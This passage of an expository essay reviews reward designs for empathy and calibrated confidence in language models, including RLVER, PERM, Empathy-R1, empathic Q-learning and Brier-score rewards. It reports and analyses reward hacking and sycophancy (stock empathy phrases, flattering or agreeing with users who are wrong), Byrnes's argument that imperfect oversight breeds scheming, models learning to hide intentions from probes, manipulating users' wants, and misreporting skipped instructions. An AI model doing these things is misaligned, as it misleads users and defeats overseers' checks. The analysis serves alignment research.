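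But DeepSeek-V3 is a learned model too, and it generates the reasons itself. A reader can use them to check whether a score fits the character's description, but not whether a real person in that situation would feel the same. Earlier work on the simulator, which the researchers cite, found that its scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire and with empathy ratings of individual messages. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that the correlation holds once a policy has been trained to raise the scores.

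The emotion score also doesn't measure whether the reply is true. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes it did nothing wrong and wants the policy to agree. The instructions for updating the score cover whether a reply fits what the character wants, but not whether the character is right. Agreeing is therefore the obvious way to earn a high reward in these scenarios, which makes them close to direct training in sycophancy. Another 132 scenarios partly counteract this. In those, the character wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so a policy that flattered everyone should lose points.

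The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and tested it on 100 new scenarios from the same simulator, which they call the Sentient benchmark. The table gives the results for their best version.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient benchmark (emotional support) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat with a simulated user | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
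| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

On the Sentient benchmark, the trained model nearly matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which scored 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's performance in mathematics and programming hardly changed, which is good evidence that this training doesn't broadly damage a model's abilities. But this tells us little about accuracy in emotional conversations, because a model can solve equations as well as before and still stop correcting people who are upset and wrong.

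The best version writes a plan before each reply. Versions without this step tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", but still scored 61.7 or 68.3, depending on the training algorithm. If stock phrases made up much of what those versions wrote, the simulated users were easy to please. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses the character's goal.

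They also built a stricter simulator, which reveals less about what the character needs and rewards a reply only if it addresses the character's goal. Training with it produced worse models. The version with planning reached only 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, and the version without planning reached 19.8. Even when tested with the stricter simulator, models trained with the easier one scored higher (59.6 against 44.7 with planning). The researchers suggest that a reserved, demanding user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Designers therefore can't simply make the judge stricter, because the policy has to earn some reward before training can reinforce anything.

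An analysis of the replies during training found much more praise and "deep empathy", while advice stayed rare. The researchers describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That seems too generous, because DeepSeek-V3 both labelled the replies and played the user, and offering a solution to the man who missed his housing benefit deadline would have been the empathetic response. The researchers argue more convincingly against one kind of proxy gaming. Reply lengths didn't rise with the emotion scores, so the model wasn't earning its reward just by writing more.

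A later test by another group found a much smaller improvement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, ran RLVER's released model on EQ-Bench3, which tests emotional intelligence in complicated social situations and uses a language model to score responses from 0 to 100. RLVER's model scored 61.8, while the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.1. The group was presenting a competing method, and the full gain should not be expected to carry over because EQ-Bench3 includes conflicts and dilemmas that differ from RLVER's supportive conversations. Still, a rise of 66 points on one test and less than 2 on the other suggests that much of what the model learned was how to score well with this particular simulator.

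### Three judged scores and a penalty

The competing method, PERM, uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge to score single replies. It draws on a 1981 theory by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard that describes empathy as a cycle. The supporter has to understand the other person and express that understanding, and the other person has to take it in. PERM scores each step.

The policy first writes an analysis of the person's situation and then writes a reply. The judge gives three scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1:

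- Resonation (r) measures how well the analysis understands the person's feelings, their causes and the needs behind them.
- Expression (x) measures how well the reply conveys that understanding, with low marks for formulas such as "I know how you feel".
- Reception (c) is the judge's estimate of whether the person would feel supported.

PERM combines the three with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

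E = 3 / (1/r + 1/x + 1/c)

If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.70 but their harmonic mean is 0.54. Beautiful wording therefore can't easily make up for a poor understanding of the person.

A fourth score, B, takes the point of view of a bystander. It is high when the reply is concise, clear and factually accurate, without repetition or flattery. The full reward subtracts a penalty for a low bystander score and another for long replies:

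R = E − 0.5 × (1 − B) − 0.001 × max(L − 768, 0)

L is the length of the reply in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. A reply with a bystander score of 0.8 loses 0.1, and so does a reply that runs 100 tokens past the limit.

The bystander score adds accuracy to the reward, but only as one part of a grade for general quality. A short, clear reply might lose few points for one false claim. The judge also has no reference answer, so it can only detect errors that it recognises unaided.

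Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, to which GPT-4o had added details about the speakers and their situations. They compared PERM with several other ways of training the same model.

| Training method | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Imitating human replies | 38.2 |
| Imitating replies by GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with PARTNER's kind of reward | 59.7 |
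| Reinforcement learning with a general reward model | 62.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with PERM | 66.6 |

Imitating people scored far below PERM. The researchers blame the uneven quality of the human replies, which seems plausible, since ordinary people wrote them as casual conversation. The replies may also be too short and informal to suit a judge of complicated social situations. Either way, the low score doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is a bad way to teach empathy, because imitating GPT-4o-mini did far less harm.

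The researchers trained versions without each score to see what it contributed. Removing resonation, the score for understanding, caused the largest drop, from 66.6 to 62.3. Removing expression, the score for wording, lowered the result only to 66.2, although in this design wording also affects reception.

Removing the bystander penalty raised the warmth rating from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 and the rating for demonstrated empathy from 14.3 to 14.6. But the rating for balancing emotional understanding with practical help fell from 13.4 to 12.5, and the overall score fell to 64.9. The researchers say that training with a weak or missing penalty produced fawning replies that didn't really solve the problem. This is a modest but clear case of proxy gaming, since the policy became better at sounding empathetic but worse at helping. Once the penalty was in place, its weight hardly mattered, with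 overall scores of 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4 for weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

The instructions for scoring resonation create a different risk, because they could reward the model for finding feelings that a person doesn't have. An analysis that correctly identifies the stated emotion and its immediate cause gets 3 out of 5. To get a 4 or 5, it has to find subtle or mixed feelings and connect them to the person's deeper concerns. In one of the researchers' examples, Emily, a mother at home, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The trained model replies that such moments can feel "deeply peaceful and a little bittersweet" and tells her that she deserves this peace. The researchers consider this a deeper understanding because the invented scenario calls the quiet moment rare, which hints at exhaustion. A real Emily might just be enjoying the quiet, but the judge can't ask her and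 can only compare the analysis with the scenario.

In a blind study, 68 people compared replies from PERM with replies from other models. They preferred PERM's empathy to the untrained model's 62.5% of the time on EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3. Against a model trained with a general reward model, they preferred PERM's empathy 66.7% of the time on EQ-Bench3 but 50% on EmpatheticDialogues, plus or minus about ten points. So on the kind of conversation PERM was trained on, people did not find it more empathetic than the model trained with a general reward, even though PERM's training used three specialised empathy scores. They did think PERM handled those situations better overall, preferring it 61.1% of the time.

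### Other recent designs

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy much less detailed feedback. It trains a Chinese model to answer long posts from people seeking counselling. The model first works through the person's emotions, the beliefs behind them, what the person wants and how to respond. It gets one point for following this format and another if its answer passes a check for relevance and empathy.

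For that check, the researchers trained a reward model that represents each post and each answer as a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. It was trained to place professional counsellors' answers close to the posts they addressed, and generic or emotionally mismatched answers farther away. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns the point if its similarity passes a fixed threshold. Higher similarity earns nothing more, so the policy has no reason to keep adding sympathy after that. But the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer has the right format and passes the threshold.

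Twenty members of the public ranked the answers of six models to 100 posts. They put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time, and the next best model came first 16.3% of the time. On posts from an older dataset, the lead was smaller, 37.5% to 28.0%. The rankings covered fluency and practical suggestions as well as comfort, so they don't isolate empathy.

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is closer to PERM in that it uses an AI judge to score replies against a rubric. Yuan and colleagues wanted the model to take account of who it is talking to, because the same words can comfort one person and irritate another. They collected 671 real profiles from an online personality forum and had GPT-4o play those people in about 22,000 conversations. They trained the model on the easier conversations with supervised fine-tuning and on the harder ones with GRPO, using the judge's scores as the reward.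 They report gains in empathy, emotion recognition and safety on four base models. The real profiles may make the simulated users more varied than invented ones, but GPT-4o still generated each person's words and feelings.

Echo-N1 uses the more common method of learning from comparisons. According to Wang, Zheng and colleagues, it trains a reward model on many preference pairs. This avoids having to define empathy, but the score can also reflect other preferences.

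### Who gave the scores and who checked them

| Design | Source of the empathy reward | Automatic test | People who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | Classifier trained on EPITOME labels | The same classifier | Six graduate students in clinical psychology |
| Self-help chatbot | Classifier trained on lines rated for empathy | None for empathy | 42 people who used the chatbot |
| EmpRL | Three classifiers trained on EPITOME labels | The same classifiers | Three graduate students from the research team |
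| RLVER | DeepSeek-V3 playing a user | DeepSeek-V3 playing a user in new scenarios | None in the main results |
| PERM | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | EQ-Bench3, which a language model scores on other criteria | 68 online participants |
| Empathy-R1 | Reward model trained on counsellors' answers | Similarity to human answers and variety of wording | 20 members of the public |

Each of these rewards comes from a model. People contribute only indirectly, by supplying the labels or answers that a classifier learned from or by writing the instructions that a judge follows. This is hard to avoid, because training needs far more scores than people could supply, but it makes the choice of the final test very important. If the scorer used in training also scores the test, a high result can mean that the policy has become more empathetic or that it has learned what the scorer tends to reward. Testing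 on new scenarios doesn't separate these possibilities if the same model still does the scoring.

PERM's results are more convincing than RLVER's, even though it gained only 6.5 points, because the gain was on a benchmark with different criteria and people who didn't know which model wrote which reply mostly agreed that it had improved. The benchmark isn't fully independent, since a language model also scores it and may favor the same kind of empathetic prose as GPT-4o-mini. Empathy-R1's human rankings are also fairly good evidence that its answers improved, but not that its empathy score caused the improvement, because the model also learned a new format and imitated 200 selected answers.

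In nearly all of this work, the people who need the empathy don't get to judge it. The psychology students judged PARTNER's edits in place of the TalkLife users who had written the posts in real distress. PERM's participants judged replies to situations that weren't their own. Kumar and colleagues found that experts' ratings of empathy can bear little relation to the recipient's own ratings.

The chatbot trial came closest to asking recipients, since its participants had talked to the system themselves, but the researchers didn't require them to be in distress. Caution partly explains why studies haven't asked distressed people directly. Sharma, Lin and colleagues warn that a bad reply to someone at risk of self-harm could be deadly, and they removed posts with explicit suicidal language from their data. That is a good reason to keep an untested model away from people in crisis, but researchers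 could still ask willing adults who have had a bad week at work or a quarrel at home whether the reply they got made them feel understood.

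## Rewarding effects on other people instead of empathic wording

Even if developers asked people whether a model's replies made them feel understood, the reward would still measure how the replies came across. A different approach makes the reward depend on how other people fare. The comforting reply about antibiotics would then score badly, because the person would take useless tablets that can have side effects. The plain reply about the housing benefit form would score well if the man got his benefit.

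The simplest version is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − β)·R_self + β·(estimate of R_other)

R_self is the reward for the agent's own task, where an agent is any system that acts, such as a robot or a chat assistant. R_other is how well someone else is doing. The weight β (different from the β in the drift penalty) sets how much the other's welfare counts, from 0, where it is ignored, to 1, where nothing else counts. R_other is difficult to estimate because nobody gives the agent a number for it. RLVER used a simulated user to get this number, but an agent could also estimate it from its own experience.

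### A robot and a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot. In deep Q-learning, a neural network learns to predict how much reward will follow from each possible action, counting later rewards for less. This prediction is the action's value, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest one. Bussmann and colleagues added a second network and trained the two together:

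1. The robot acts, and the ordinary network learns from the reward the robot receives.
2. The program constructs a version of the new situation in which the robot and the other creature have swapped places. The ordinary network estimates how much reward the robot could expect there.
3. The second network learns a weighted sum of the value of the robot's real situation and the value of the swapped one.
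4. The robot chooses its next action with the second network.

The method therefore mixes learned values, not raw rewards, which lets it take account of harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet. (Bussmann and colleagues define their β the other way round, as selfishness. Here it remains the weight on the other creature.)

In one experiment, the robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The round ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat disappears. The robot's own reward gives it no reason to spare the cat, and it does better once the cat is gone because nothing else on the grid can harm it.

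Suppose, with invented numbers, that heading for the cat is worth 60 to the robot and leaves the cat in a position worth 10 to the cat, while keeping away is worth 50 to each. A robot that considers only its own value heads for the cat. If it weights both values equally, heading for the cat averages 35 and keeping away averages 50, so the robot keeps away. It makes the same choice whenever β, the weight on the cat's value, is above 0.2.

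The trained robots behaved much like this. Those with more weight on the cat harmed it less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average. They eventually learned to survive without harming it. An ordinary robot with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat also learned to spare it, so a designer who foresees a harm can penalise it directly. The swap is more useful for harms the designer didn't foresee.

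In the other experiment, the robot and a simulated human, who also moves at random, collect nine batteries. Each one's first battery is worth 1 point to them, their second 0.9, and so on. All nine are worth 5.4 points if one of them collects them all, but a split of five and four is worth 7.4 in total. The batteries were divided most equally when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight. A robot that gave the human no weight hoarded batteries, and one that gave the human three-quarters of the weight ended up with fewer than the human did.

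These are toy worlds, each with one other creature that doesn't learn or react. The researchers also wrote the swapping code by hand, and it used the cat's position even when the robot couldn't see the cat. *EMOTE* (2023) learned the swap with a network that translates another agent's situation into an equivalent one for the learner. In small games, the network translated the other agent's pellets into the learner's own, and mostly translated the learner's pellets, which didn't matter to the other agent, into bare floor. So an agent can learn some of what matters to another agent without a programmer listing it, at least in a simple game.

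### Kindness in a conversation

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes something similar for language models. Hewson worries that human feedback trains a model to appear kind while other motives, such as curiosity or a drive for influence, shape what it pursues. He suggests adding kindness as a motive, which he defines as maximising another individual's reward.

The method relies on roles being easy to swap in a conversation. The model replies to a person and then writes the person's next message. The program switches the name labels, so that the model appears to be in the person's position, and trains the model on the rewards it would have received there. This assumes that the person wants what the model's reward functions reward, and that the model can predict what the person would write. Hewson presents the algorithm without an experiment.

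He admits that the assumption about what people want is far from the truth, but the design has two further problems. A reward model trained on human feedback scores how good a message is as an assistant's reply. If it scored the person's message, it would probably favour polite, well-written messages, which are poor evidence that the person is doing well. Someone whose problem the model has just solved might write "ok thx". The model being trained also writes the person's message, which determines its own reward, so training could teach it to invent more agreeable people. RLVER, by contrast, used a separate model to play the user.

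### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) objects to a much larger class of rewards. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A reward model that scores a reply fits this definition, as do all the empathy scorers described earlier. Hewson calls the motive in his kindness reward intrinsic, but the reward also fits because it scores the text of a conversation.

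Byrnes argues that under such a reward, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. No overseer catches every lie, so training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules." He expects a capable learner to end up with the first policy. He thinks setting traps doesn't help much. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, but he will still leave if a riot opens the gates.

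Byrnes makes this argument mainly about future AI that gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning and can plan far ahead. He thinks today's language models get most of theirs from imitating text. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that AI assistants could help them keep up as agents improve. Byrnes toned down part of his argument in response, but he still holds that imperfect oversight would produce an AI that would break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it, even if it never got the chance. Shah's standard seems more useful to a designer who wants to know whether a system will do harm, but an empathy judge that rewards stock phrases doesn't meet it.

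Human compassion gives Byrnes his example of a different kind of reward. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even if nobody is watching and they could safely ignore it. He concludes that the brain's reward depends partly on what a person believes. The puzzle is how evolution could have built this, since each brain learns its concepts from scratch and the genes can't point to the one that means "my friend is unhappy". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches his answer:

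1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and other simple signs of people.
2. A learned predictor picks up which thoughts accompany those signs, so it later responds when someone merely thinks about a friend.
3. The predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is really there, so it doesn't unlearn its response to absent friends.
4. When it responds, the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body and treats whatever feeling comes up as the other person's.

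Byrnes is sure of the inborn detectors and the learned predictor, and fairly confident about the rest. But he calls the specific instincts he builds from these parts "much more new and speculative". *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
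| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Approval matters most to the argument about AI in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). People constantly imagine how their friends would see them, and the essay suggests that this is why they take pride in following rules even when they are alone. It argues that pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule wouldn't have this effect, because the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following rules.

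Byrnes says that nobody knows how to put an approval reward into an AI, and that he hasn't worked out all the details of how it operates in people. Even a faithful copy of the human reward might behave differently in a machine that never grew up with a human body in a human society. Language models already show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people, and he takes no side on whether it will last as they become more powerful. His account is a hypothesis about brains and a plan for research. He has not trained an AI this way, and he told a reader he wasn't claiming approval rewards would definitely make AI safe.

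Other researchers doubt that anyone needs to copy human drives. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict its own rewards, because another's pain resembles one's own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Byrnes seems right about agents that keep learning. Another's pain never lowers such an agent's own reward, so it would soon learn to tell the two apart. Empathic deep Q-learning avoids this only because its designers put the other creature's position into the training target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues separately that an AI's motives can be quite alien as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets.

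### Whose welfare counts

Bussmann and colleagues' robot considers only the nearest other creature. If it considered several, the designer would have to choose how to combine their welfare. Suppose one action leaves three people with welfare of 9, 9 and 1, and another leaves them all with 5. The first action is better by average welfare (6.3 against 5), but the second is better by the welfare of the worst-off person (5 against 1). Bussmann and colleagues mention both rules and leave the choice open.

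A chat assistant also affects people who aren't in the conversation. If a user wants help writing a humiliating message to a former partner, a reward based only on the user's welfare could favour helping. Hewson acknowledges this gap and leaves it for future work.

Human sympathy is an unreliable guide to whose welfare should count. Byrnes notes that people have been indifferent to the suffering of slaves and can feel strong concern for teddy bears. In his account, sympathy also reverses when the brain classes someone as an enemy. A reader objected that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier, which suggests that this account is at least too simple. Byrnes considers the two hostile rewards less important for AI. Leaving them out would avoid deliberately building spite into the AI, but the designer would still have to decide whose welfare counts.

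### Working out what someone wants

An agent that uses its own experience to judge what is bad for others does best with harms that nearly everyone shares. Falling from a height is bad for both robots and cats. But a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, and doing the same to a cat would injure it. In conversation, the same mistake leads a model to treat a bereaved daughter as devastated when she is mostly relieved.

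Bussmann and colleagues suggest using projection only as a first guess about an unfamiliar agent. The other agent could then signal when something has hurt it, or the learner could infer its goals from its behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Hewson similarly wants a model to learn a person's rewards from their actions, using parts of the network that have little to do with the model's own behaviour. Neither tested these additions. EMOTE did learn from another agent, but not from a person, who may have mixed feelings and a reason to hide them.

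People also choose which feelings to show. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a reason to display whichever ones get results. A user who learned that an assistant gives in when users seem distressed could pretend to be distressed. An agent that discounted displays of distress would avoid this manipulation, but would sometimes doubt people who are really suffering.

### Making people easier to please

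An agent can raise someone's welfare score by improving their life or by changing what satisfies them. Suppose a lonely user wants more friends. An assistant could help them find a club and get through an awkward first evening, or it could gradually persuade them that chatting with it is enough company. If the reward is the user's reported satisfaction, persuasion may well be the quicker way to raise it.

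Bussmann and colleagues' robot can't cheat like this because it judges the cat's position entirely by its own standards, so changing the cat's tastes would gain it nothing. But that also means it can't respect the cat's tastes. The obvious improvement is to make the estimate follow what a person actually wants, but the more closely it does so, the more an agent can gain by changing what the person wants. This looks like the most serious difficulty for the approach.

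Hewson's partial answer is that human rewards already include a desire for autonomy and freedom, so an agent that really maximised them would not override people's choices. This works if the agent's estimate of those rewards includes how people feel about having their wants changed, and if they still mind afterwards. A designer could instead judge every result by what the person wanted at the start, but then a good teacher would get no credit when a student came to love something new.

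Hewson also cites a proposal by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who define altruism as keeping as many states as possible open to another agent. An agent rewarded for this doesn't have to guess what the other wants and has no incentive to change those wants. But more options don't necessarily make someone better off. A grieving person, for example, may have plenty of options and not need any of them.

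Byrnes finds the problem in human sympathy itself, which he writes would on its own give people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, against the friend's wishes. He thinks people mostly don't do this because the approval drive pushes the other way and usually wins. If so, an AI with sympathy alone could be dangerous, and a designer would need to balance the two drives correctly without having built either before.

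### Scoring a thought

A reward that depends on an AI's thoughts needs some way to read them. This could be a probe, a small program that scores the network's internal activity for something like concern about the user. The score is still a proxy. Training changes the network that the probe reads, so the model can learn to produce high-scoring activity without the concern that used to accompany it. It can also learn to hide bad intentions from the probe, which would make the probe useless for checking the model.

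In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes agrees that this kind of training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models as developers build them now. He thinks brains partly escape the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately, and reward changes only desires, while beliefs change when they fail to predict what happens. If a friend is miserable, the belief that she is miserable keeps predicting what she will do, so the brain can't simply rewrite it to make the bad feeling stop. This separation removes the direct pressure to disguise thoughts. But as Byrnes added in a correction a week after publication, if an agent happens to think of two deceptive plans and the probe detects only one, reward will still strengthen the other.

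People game their own sympathy too. *Social drives 1* describes how someone who finds a friend's suffering painful can help, but can also look away, decide that the friend is fine, or start to see the friend as an enemy. All of these stop the bad feeling, but only helping benefits the friend. Byrnes therefore doesn't claim that the human version is robust.

One reader of the defence suggested building such a separation into an AI with gradient routing, which could confine the reward's updates to the parts of a network that hold its desires, but warned that it isn't clear such parts exist. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger of training on a probe varies with how easily a model can disguise the relevant activity without impairing its own thinking, and with how strongly training pushes it to keep that activity. If that is right, a probe for something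 the model needs to do its job would be safer than a probe for a sign of concern it could do without. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying these methods, while acknowledging the fear that AI companies would adopt them and break the tools that safety researchers rely on.

A reader of Byrnes's essay on behaviorist rewards asked whether his argument also applies to any imperfect reward for thoughts, since an agent could learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He already counted curiosity, which also depends on what goes on inside the agent, as a drive that makes AI harder to keep safe. Reading thoughts may make faking harder, but experiments are needed to find out how much. Another commenter proposed starting with a toy problem in which an agent should use some information and ignore the rest, as when a programming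 model sometimes sees the tests it has to pass. Researchers could then vary the reward for thoughts and see which versions lead the agent to cheat quickly, slowly or not at all.

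## Turning transparency into a reward

Most methods for rewarding transparency score what the model writes about itself, because nobody can reliably read a model's thoughts. In the antibiotics example, transparency was a single number, T, but people use the word for at least four things, and a score for one often predicts the others poorly.

### Four meanings of transparency

In a good reply to the person with flu, the model could say how sure it is that the tablets won't help. It could give an explanation the person can check, for instance by pointing to the leaflet in the box, which lists the infections the tablets treat. If the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, that text could be a true record of how it reached the answer. The model could also report its failings, such as having cited a source from memory when the person asked for a recent one.

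| Kind of transparency | What a scorer has to compare | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The confidence and how often such answers are right | "95% sure" on answers that are right 60% of the time |
| Checkable explanation | Each step or source and the claim it supports | A real leaflet that doesn't mention flu |
| Written reasoning | The text and whatever actually produced the answer | A tidy derivation that the model wrote after copying the answer |
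| Report of failings | The report and what the model did | "I followed every instruction", when it skipped one |

A model can manage some of these and fail at others. Suppose a model opens a file it was told to leave alone, copies the answer to a maths problem, and then writes a valid proof. Its confidence is justified and anyone can check the proof, but if neither its reasoning nor its report mentions the file, both are misleading. Another model might explain exactly how it reached an answer but be far too sure of it. If a designer averages the four scores into one T, these two models might be indistinguishable.

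When users ask for transparency, most probably want an explanation they can check. Scoring one is slow because a judge has to work through every source and step, and an unsound step that convinces the judge gets the same reward as a sound one. Even if every step is sound, the explanation doesn't establish how the model reached its answer, because the model can construct the explanation afterwards.

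### Why honest confidence earns the most

Stated confidence is the easiest of the four to score, at least when a question has a known answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give, along with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. The first c is the usual point for accuracy. The squared part is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It grows as q moves away from c. A correct answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong one at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one at zero confidence earns 0.

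Now suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the stated confidence affects only the last square, which can't fall below zero. The model does best by making it zero, which means stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p². If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the possibilities look like this:

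| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 |

This score penalizes underconfidence exactly as much as overconfidence, so a policy can't raise it by hedging everything. For example, a model loses reward if it sounds unsure whether antibiotics cure flu when it has every reason to be sure they don't.

The accuracy point also prevents a form of proxy gaming. Without it, the reward would be −(q − c)², and a model could get the maximum score of 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of success would earn −0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, invite this behaviour, particularly in larger models. With the accuracy point, the honest attempt earns 0.49 on average, while the deliberate mistake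 still earns 0. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence truthfully.

This guarantee depends on the size of the accuracy reward. If a right answer earned half a point for accuracy instead of a full point, an honest reply would earn p² − p/2 on average. That is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions a deliberate mistake would again earn more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey that covers this reward, gives accuracy an adjustable weight and calibration the rest. In that form, the guarantee holds only if accuracy gets at least half the weight.

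Replacing the Brier score with log loss, another standard penalty for forecasts, breaks the guarantee. With one point for accuracy, an honest answer that has an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average under log loss, while the deliberate mistake earns 0. A larger accuracy weight narrows the range of hard questions where the deliberate mistake earns more, but never eliminates it.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the formula a more practical meaning by deriving it from a system that shows an answer only if the stated confidence reaches some threshold t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and a withheld one scores 0. At a threshold of 0.9, one mistake cancels nine right answers, which might suit questions about medicines. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the reward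 that Damani and colleagues use.

So the reward gives equal weight to every level of caution, which isn't always what a designer wants. A model that states 99% confidence when its true chance of being right is 90% loses only 0.0081 on average, but one mistake in ten and one in a hundred are very different risks to someone deciding whether to take a tablet.

### What training on confidence achieved

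Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model used for empathy training in RLVER and PERM, starting from a version trained only on general text. The main task used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then its confidence. The researchers used GRPO with 32 replies to each question and trained a second copy of the model for accuracy alone.

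Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. An error of 0.10 means the stated confidence was off by ten percentage points on average. The "other tests" column covers six sets of questions that the models had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

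| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for accuracy, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

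The confidence reward cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The accuracy-only model seems to have learned to output near-100% confidence for every answer. A model that is right 63% of the time and always outputs 100% confidence would have an error of exactly 0.37. On unfamiliar questions, training for accuracy alone made calibration worse than before training.

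A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random from the HotpotQA results, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but a user who relied on the stated confidence for a single important answer would often go wrong.

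The reward is higher when a model distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another. Its average reward per question is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence for both, and 0.45 if it states 90% and 30%. So the modest separation probably reflects this small model's limited ability to judge its own answers more than a fault in the formula.

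The improvement also carried over only partly to new subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that an error of 0.21 is still high. They also sampled several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The model's confidence in the different answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 on unfamiliar tests, so it could give fairly high confidence to two contradictory answers.

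The trained model also writes an analysis of its doubts, but most of the gain came from the reward. When the researchers asked the accuracy-only model to write such an analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

In the maths experiments, rewarding confidence scores improved calibration but did little for explanations. Training on 15,000 problems with the confidence reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 when only accuracy was rewarded, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%). But the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps in the solution. The reward scored the final confidence score and not the text before it, so the model could become better calibrated without explaining its doubts any better.

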